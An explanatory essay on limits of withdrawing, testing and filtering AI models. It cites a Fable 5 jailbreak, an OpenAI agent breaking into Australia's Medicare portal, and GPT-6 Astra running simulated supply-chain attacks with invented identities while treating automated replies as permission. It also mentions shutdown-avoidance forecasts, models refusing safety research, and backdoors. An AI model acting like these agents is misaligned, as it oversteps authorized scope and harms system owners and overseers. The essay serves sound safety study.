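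Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

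The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that applying the same standard elsewhere would halt almost all new releases.

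Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But if its tests were sound, the suspension prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. It also took Mythos 5 away from people using it for defence. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, written for law firms, concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single model. As more customers depend on a model, its developer will find it harder to withdraw.

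To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic in effect rolls back individual requests while Fable 5 handles the rest. The classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests made during ordinary programming.

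This episode also raises the question of who should decide to withdraw a model. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that two members of Congress have introduced the Frontier Act, a bill that would let the US government suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

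### Estimating the harm before a rollback

A rough estimate of the harm that a faulty model does before its developer replaces it is

H = f × (D + R)

where f is the number of failures per day, D is the number of days needed to detect the fault, and R is the number of days needed to respond.

The GPT-4o update gives realistic values of about 3 days for D, from the start of the release to Sunday, and 2 days for R, from Sunday until the rollback finished. OpenAI has not published a failure rate, so f is a guess. Suppose 500 million weekly users averaged one conversation a week in which sycophancy could matter, or about 70 million a day. If one in a thousand of these conversations did some harm, f is 70,000 and the total over five days is 350,000. If the new system prompt halved the rate for the last two days, the total falls to 280,000.

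The table compares this with a fault that takes 60 days to detect.

| Days to detect | Days to respond | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 350,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 210,000 |
| 60 | 2 | 4,340,000 |
| 60 | 0 | 4,200,000 |

An instant rollback would prevent 40% of the harm from the quickly detected fault but only about 3% of the harm from the slowly detected one. For faults that are hard to notice, a developer gains much more from better monitoring than from a faster rollback.

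The estimate assumes that all failures are equally serious and occur at a constant rate, but the rate is unlikely to stay constant if attackers share a method. If a jailbreak causes 10 harmful answers on the first day and the number doubles daily, the total is 10,230 after 10 days and about 10.5 million after 20. Late detection would therefore allow far more harmful answers than the simple formula implies.

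The benefit of a rollback also depends on the version it restores. If the old version fails 20,000 times a day and the new one 70,000, the rollback prevents 50,000 failures a day. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025, so the version it restored probably had some of the same fault.

### The Medicare portal

When an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, most of the delay was in detecting the breach. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model was experimental, that OpenAI never intended to release it, and that it ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI had assigned it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics.

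Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, early on 19 June (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

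The portal therefore had a known way in for 88 days before the agency confirmed it. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find out what its agent had done and another 29 to tell the agency, which then took 5 to confirm it. If OpenAI had sent the email on 12 August, the total would still have been 59 days.

OpenAI might have taken even longer to find the intrusion without an unrelated break-in. It began reviewing earlier activity only after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and the review had to cover "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Australia's systems also failed to detect the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, saying that the government's investigation would examine why.

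Quickly rolling back or withdrawing the model would not have prevented this breach. The model was not in public use, and it had already run commands on the server, copied internal files and written files of its own before anyone could have switched it off. In an email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Its public statement later that month, as relayed by IT-Online, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Only the owner of a system can replace its credentials, so an incomplete first report can prolong the danger. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed medical records.

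OpenAI apologized for the breaches and its handling of them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. Any earlier breach this review uncovers could have gone unnoticed for up to 11 months.

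Australia plans to make such reports compulsory. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose these incidents, and that the government has accepted all the recommendations of a review that followed the breach. The review made 18 recommendations, including fixed time limits for reporting, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. OpenAI commented publicly on another case, which it called the "wiki incident", only after Reuters had reported it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes OpenAI's admission that the industry has no clear standard for reporting a model's unintended behaviour.

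A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to tell the agency, but not the 54 days before that, unless the law also gave companies a reason to look for incidents. Another of the Australian recommendations might give them that reason by making it a crime for a company to develop a model that engages in harmful activity if the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

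Finding an old incident also requires old records. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate jailbreaks, and says even this has lost it some goodwill. If a customer's misuse took as long to discover as the Medicare breach did, the records of it would already be gone.

### Copies beyond the developer's reach

Developers cannot withdraw open-weight models, and many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). They can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. People who use a broken cipher have a reason to upgrade because they are usually the ones it endangers, but somebody who wants a model's help with a crime has a reason to keep the faulty version.

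A developer also cannot withdraw a stolen copy of a model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about three hours. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic from the server to 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take 13 days, which would give its security staff much more time to notice. But once the thief has a complete copy, the developer cannot roll it back or keep the outside filters running, and the thief can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

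RAND, an American research organization, has studied how to prevent such thefts. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) builds on RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which matched five levels of security to five levels of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but the techniques used to build the model are much harder to contain because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. They list 44 ways this knowledge could escape. The experts they consulted thought attackers at every level could readily exploit human weaknesses, since an employee can give away a valuable idea in casual conversation.

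Their main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. Some developers are far from doing this. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders about overly broad access to internal documents and a shared store of code. OpenAI says the store does not contain its model weights and that separate systems protect its most sensitive projects. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom they accuse of planting an audio recorder in a conference room used by executives.

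A competitor that steals a developer's techniques could use them to build a similar model after the original is withdrawn. The highest levels of protection against theft would require isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel, and some might need government help. Even without theft, matching a withdrawn model gets easier over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years after a developer withdraws a model, someone else could match it with an eighth of the computing power needed at the time of withdrawal.

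Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September 2026, three US agencies warned of such campaigns and named six companies based in China, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China rejects the accusations, and Transformer cautions that nobody outside the company that developed Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model, knows how much of the model's ability came from distillation. Blocking an account stops further collection, but the developer cannot retrieve the answers already saved. Some buyers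 also obtain logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

### Stored weights and stored messages

An AI developer that has kept its weights private is in a much better position than someone whose encrypted messages an eavesdropper has recorded. Outsiders can't use a new jailbreak on a withdrawn model, but a new attack on the cipher can still expose the recorded messages. The developer may also have logs of what the model did and who used it, whereas the victim of an eavesdropper usually doesn't know which messages were copied.

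Theft or publication of the weights removes most of this advantage. Anyone with a copy can try every attack that researchers later discover, as an eavesdropper can with recorded messages, and the developer cannot update that copy to stop them. The developer is worse off than the cipher designer in one respect, because stolen weights are usable immediately, while a recorded message stays unreadable until somebody breaks the cipher or obtains the key, and many secrets lose their value in the meantime. Stolen weights also lose some value as better models appear, but the model remains just as able to help with a dangerous task.

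Replacing a model does not undo what it has already done in other people's systems. An eavesdropper who breaks a cipher gets information and must then decide what to do with it. An AI agent can immediately use what it finds, for example by logging in with a stolen password or leaving a program running on someone else's server. That program will keep running after the developer has replaced the model, until the server's owner finds it or the developer tells them where to look.

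## Testing before release

A fault that a developer finds before release does no damage in other people's systems, and looking for faults in a model can take unusually little effort. The developer can copy the weights onto many machines, give every copy the same input and compare the results. Answering doesn't change the weights of today's models, so every run starts from the same state, and nothing carries over from earlier runs unless somebody gives the model a record of them.

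### Repeatable experiments

A language model normally picks each token at random, using probabilities computed from the text so far, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A tester can estimate how often a prompt leads to a dangerous answer by running it 1,000 times and counting. The tester can also reproduce a particular answer for study by fixing the random choices, although tiny differences in how processors round numbers sometimes change the result.

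In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Belrose and Pope propose controlled experiments in which developers run a model in many simulated environments, both with and without a given intervention, such as a change to its activations. Suppose a model gives 80 dishonest answers to 1,000 questions, and only 20 when researchers steer it towards honesty. If nothing else differed between the two sets of runs, then apart from random variation the steering must have caused the improvement. A psychologist can't do this with a person, who will remember the first session during the second. Belrose and Pope conclude that AI systems should become more controllable faster than people do.

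This is a large advantage over psychologists but not over cipher designers, who could also repeat any trial exactly. It also helps only with situations that somebody thinks to simulate. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* objects that developers who can run experiments may still fail to foresee some problems, especially if a capable model can tell a simulation from the real world. It also points out that a future system might consist of many models that oversee and report on one another. If running that system once takes all the developer's computing power, the developer cannot run a second copy alongside it, and testing takes a lot of computing power.

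Testing agents, which work on a task for hours by themselves, already costs much more than testing chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy for models to break into, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $168 each, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and a million would cost $168 million.

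AISI has published a tool, optstop, that can save testers money by continuing a test where the result is still uncertain and stopping where the estimate is already precise. But AISI also found that the usual caps on an agent's computing power affect how capable the agent appears. A tester who saves money by stopping runs early may therefore conclude that a model can't do something it could have done with more time.

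### The number of possible prompts

No budget would be enough to try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵ choices for each position, so the number of different prompts of 1,000 tokens is

(10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

Nearly all possible 1,000-token prompts are gibberish, but excluding those would still leave too many to test. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts.

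Testers have to use samples instead, and the number of possible prompts is less of an obstacle to this than it looks. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as accurate in a country of 300 million people as in one of 3 million. Similarly, what a developer can learn from a sample of prompts depends on the sample's size and how the developer chose it, not on how many prompts exist.

### What a million clean trials show

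Suppose that a model fails with some unknown probability p each time somebody uses it, and that a tester runs n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean result would be very unlikely, so the tester can set aside any value of p that would make its chance less than 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

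Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a model that people use a billion times a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the trials do not exclude |
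|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

A million clean trials are therefore compatible with 3,000 failures a day, though the true number may be much lower, or even zero. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need as many trials as there are uses in three ordinary days. A company can tolerate 3,000 rude answers a day, but not 3,000 sets of working instructions for a nerve agent.

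The rule also applies to successes. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts. The rule puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 3/12, or 25%, while the exact calculation, which matters when n is this small, gives 22%. A model that failed in up to 22% of attempts could still plausibly have produced that record.

The trials must be independent, and repeating a prompt does not add an independent trial. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always makes a model fail. A tester who runs 1,000 different prompts 1,000 times each will see no failures in a million trials about 90% of the time, because the 1,000 prompts usually include none that cause the failure. With a million different prompts, the tester would almost certainly find one.

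Some trials are also less informative than others. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to engage with the research. A model that declines a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so those runs are little evidence of what it would have done. If a tester saw no sabotage in 300 trials but the model refused in half of them, the upper bound on its sabotage rate when it takes part would be 2% instead of 1%.

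### Prompts that the tests did not contain

The rule of three holds only if people use the model in the same way as the testers did. Suppose that 2% of real conversations are in languages the testers left out, and that the model fails in one of every 1,000 of those. At a billion uses a day, that is 20,000 failures, almost seven times the bound that a million clean trials seemed to guarantee. Testers can also miss a fault because they aren't scoring it, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery.

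The bound fails completely when an attacker chooses the input, as in Yudkowsky's example of the one-kilobyte program. If one prompt in a billion defeats a model's safeguards, a million random trials have a 0.1% chance of including such a prompt. At a billion uses a day, ordinary users would send one by accident about once a day, but an attacker who finds one can send it 10,000 times.

Developers therefore also search for bad prompts deliberately. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested the model against jailbreaks it had found in earlier testing periods and used its latest automated attackers to look for new ones. Keeping a collection of old attacks and running them all against each new model takes little effort and catches faults that return, but it can't show how many attacks are missing from the collection.

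### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A tester can learn more from each prompt by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues, a team mostly from Anthropic, used this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. If a model refuses a dangerous request in 9,999 answers out of 10,000 and complies in one, the elicitation probability is 0.0001. A tester who samples one answer will almost certainly see a refusal and not learn that the probability is above zero.

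The forecast starts from the worst results in the test:

1. The tester measures the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. The tester converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. The tester takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Among n prompts, the worst should score about as high as the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and rearranging gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints a minus sign before b, apparently by mistake.)
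5. The tester converts this score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line in step 3 nearly straight at high scores.

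The assumption means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast reduces it by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of prompts | Source of the figure | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
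|---|---|---|
| 100 | Test | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | Test | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | Forecast | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | Forecast | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | Forecast | 0.065 |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the thousand test prompts would very probably see no failures, even though the worst of a million prompts would cause a failure about once in every 15 tries.

The risk from weak prompts can also add up across many prompts, as it does across an attacker's repeated attempts. Jones and colleagues found that the overall risk could be high even though no single prompt worked reliably.

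The researchers tested the method on four Anthropic models, using requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote the requests. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because they could compute that without sampling thousands of answers. They then used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

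The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. But the error averaged 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the results instead of only the worst ten. Low forecasts give a developer false confidence, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

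Forecasts of how many requests would routinely work were better, off by a factor of six or seven on average, compared with at least 2,000 for the simpler method. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale word anywhere in them. Three-quarters of the time, the method correctly predicted whether at least one request would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

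Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices that models make without any attacker. Claude wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the researchers asked each assistant multiple-choice questions that offered a chance to gain power, avoid shutdown or copy itself. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no tested assistant had favoured the bad choice, the error rose to 0.14. They acknowledge that picking an option from a list may not predict what a model does when it is free to act.

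Forecasts can also help testers decide where to spend their budget. The researchers had to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attacks. The forecasts identified the better of the two 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. When the choice made a difference of more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

The researchers acknowledge that all these results depend on the test and the deployment drawing prompts from the same source, and on users not adapting their prompts to the model. They also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, because they had to generate the larger set to know the right answer. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, since going from a thousand prompts to a billion is a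 millionfold increase, twice as far on the method's logarithmic scale as the forecasts they checked. The method fits a line to ten points, and a small error in the slope makes the forecast less accurate the further it extends.

A more basic limit is that the method needs test prompts that bring the model at least slightly closer to the bad behaviour, some more than others. A backdoor that responds only to an exact secret phrase might leave every other prompt's elicitation probability at practically zero, so the ten worst results would show no sign of it.

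### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

When a failure is common in a particular situation, testers who think of that situation need only a few runs to find it. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026, and published its results later that month. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a simulated security test in which the model could go beyond the systems it had permission to attack. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, inserting malicious code into software that other people would install. Its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

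At a rate of 29.2%, ten runs have a 97% chance of including at least one attack. The zero for GPT-5.5 is less informative. If AISI ran each model 48 times, which would fit the other two percentages, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6% on GPT-5.5's attack rate, so its true rate might be no lower than Sol's.

In an attack described in Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra picked a piece of outside software, wrote malicious code for it and invented several identities. It used these identities to submit harmless contributions and post comments supporting its own work until the simulated reviewer approved the malicious code. In some runs, Astra justified this by claiming that the attack was not dangerous or that nobody had forbidden it.

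The set-up makes the result harder to interpret. AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the figures describe the model's tendencies and not the risk from the public product. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, where a person might have refused. But Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval even after noting in its reasoning that it was probably automated. It also occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the test to a list of local systems. AISI thinks the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

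OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. In the system card, the document it publishes about a new model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

Both results can be right, because a model can improve on the company's tasks and get worse on AISI's. The company averaged results over 54,000 tasks that resemble what its engineers ask for every day. That average is weak evidence of how a model behaves in a rare situation missing from those tasks, such as the one AISI built, in which breaking the rules would help the model succeed. Astra is a more skilled attacker than Sol, so some of the difference in completed attacks may reflect ability, although AISI found that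 Astra also attempted more unauthorized activity.

OpenAI knew about this behaviour before the release. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI described outside testers' findings of simulated supply-chain attacks and fake identities in the system card but left them out of the launch announcement. Socket sells software security, so it has a commercial interest in such stories, but anyone can check this claim by comparing the two documents. OpenAI still released the model, relying on safeguards around it to block the behaviour.

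Testing did stop the release of the next version. Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests" (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Punto Informatico also links the decision to doubts about whether existing protections would be enough for future models. People who see testing before release as an advantage for AI developers would hope for decisions like this one.

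UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public about two weeks before AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December. According to OpenAI, the public version has stricter limits, and users need separate approval for its cybersecurity functions. These controls on who can use the model and for what may well reduce the risk, but they are not evidence that GPT-6.2 follows its instructions better than the version OpenAI shelved.

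AISI used earlier incidents to help design its simulations, and it thinks testers could greatly expand this approach. It also warned that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown is an unsolved problem.

### How long testers get

Outside testers often have only days to look for such failures. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some models receive no outside tests before release.

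Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. They rely on public benchmarks and standard attacks because they have no time to design a test for the specific model or to repeat one that went wrong. Building Zero Energy took more than five times the code's 20 days, so a test like that has to exist before the model arrives. Even a test prepared in advance can contain mistakes. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines, which gave them an easier start than AISI had intended.

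Copying a model saves time only if the developer allows it. A tester limited to one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could fit ten median-length runs of Zero Energy into a week, and by the rule of three, ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate above 25%. A hundred copies running in parallel would complete a thousand runs in the same week. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who have to use the public product may face request limits too low for statistically meaningful results. The product's safeguards can also hide what the underlying model can do. Evaluators can assess those abilities better if the developer lets them turn off the filters or supplies a version without safety training.

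A flaw that looks harmless at first can prove serious after more analysis. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two vulnerabilities and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with a technique that hijacks the agent through text the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI had early access to learn how the product worked, but it carried out these attacks on the version that was already public.

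Longer tests take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release while competitors are launching their own models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from evaluations over the previous few days. OpenAI launched the model on 3 September. A team that began work on the day of the announcement would have had 19 business days to examine the new finding, just short of the code's minimum. Some outside testers may have started earlier.

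Developers also keep changing a model until shortly before release. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer apply to the version people will use. Freezing the model for a month would solve this, but the developer would have to postpone its last improvements or delay the launch.

Developers can compromise by releasing a model gradually. If a developer gives a new model to 1% of its users, a service with a billion uses a day gets 10 million trials on the first day, all from real conversations. If none of them fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 300 failures a day at full scale. Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts in the same way, to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. But any failure can harm the people in the trial, and somebody has to recognize the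 failures among 10 million conversations.

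## Control over the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a fault by choosing its training data. Belrose and Pope claimed that developers fully control this data. That is formally true, since data enters a training run only when the developer's own software puts it there. But nobody has read most of the data, and developers often can't predict what a model will learn from it.

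### What developers choose and what anyone can inspect

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web. It gets most of its knowledge at this stage. Even a small research model with 6.9 billion weights may be trained on 550 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person reading 2,000 hours a year would need almost 14,000 years to finish.

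In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of how it should respond. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) used 2.15 million conversations, or around 2 billion tokens. One person would need about 50 years to read them all, so a team of 50 could do it in about a year.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. The developer writes the task, the tools and the scoring rule, which together make up an "environment". The developer can check every environment before training, but the model learns from its own attempts, which the developer can't read until training is under way.

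Outsiders can inspect very little of the training data. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told Fortune, in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), that AI companies avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and copyright risks. By contrast, people who suspected a trapdoor in a cipher could at least see the constant that worried them.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

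The most direct use of this control is to remove text that the model should not learn from. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their full filter worked as follows:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed.
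3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, estimated the probability that each remaining document was unsafe. The researchers removed those above a threshold.
4. They made up the lost text from the documents that had passed, so that the model still read the same amount, and trained it from scratch.

The keyword search is so cheap that the whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

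Lowering the filter's threshold catches more dangerous documents but also discards more harmless ones. Suppose that one in 1,000 of 400 million documents is dangerous, and that a filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would miss 4,000 dangerous documents and discard about 4 million harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their strictest filter did not use the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of that phase's documents.

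The filtered models had 6.9 billion weights. They did no better than guessing on the harder of two tests of the unwanted knowledge, in which a model has to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. The researchers saw no loss in general knowledge or common sense.

They then trained the filtered models on the missing material, as an attacker with the weights could. The models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually failed within several hundred steps. The strongest of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it, but the same training did not restore any of the filtered knowledge. The older methods probably suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model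 never acquired it.

This is the best evidence that choosing the training data can protect an open-weight model, whose developer can't rely on outside filters or a rollback. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run it could cheaply run it for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to get. Producing the collection of documents they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000.

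Filtering did not help when the missing facts were in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find such a passage can read it without a model's help. This makes the weakness less worrying in a small model, but a more capable one could explain a passage that the reader would not have understood.

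O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, has since worried that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models improve. A company that keeps its weights private could even make use of the weakness, by letting approved biologists connect the model to a database of sensitive research and refusing everyone else.

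Anthropic got a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reported a 33% reduction in harmful knowledge. Accuracy on a four-option test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, so we can't infer from this result how much filtering would remove from a model that had a lot.

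The researchers also had trouble judging their own filters. They compared six kinds of classifier on documents written by a language model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best. But when they used it as a second check on real training text, the resulting model did slightly *better* on the dangerous questions than one trained without a filter. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. For their main result they chose a smaller classifier, which did no significant damage to the model's other abilities.

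Anthropic acknowledges that certain abilities with both good and bad uses might be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can remove them without also removing some of that knowledge.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Filtering training data has worked less well for removing behaviours than for removing facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on it. They suggest that a developer can filter out a precise scientific fact because it appears in only a few documents, but that a tendency such as rudeness can develop without depending on any particular document.

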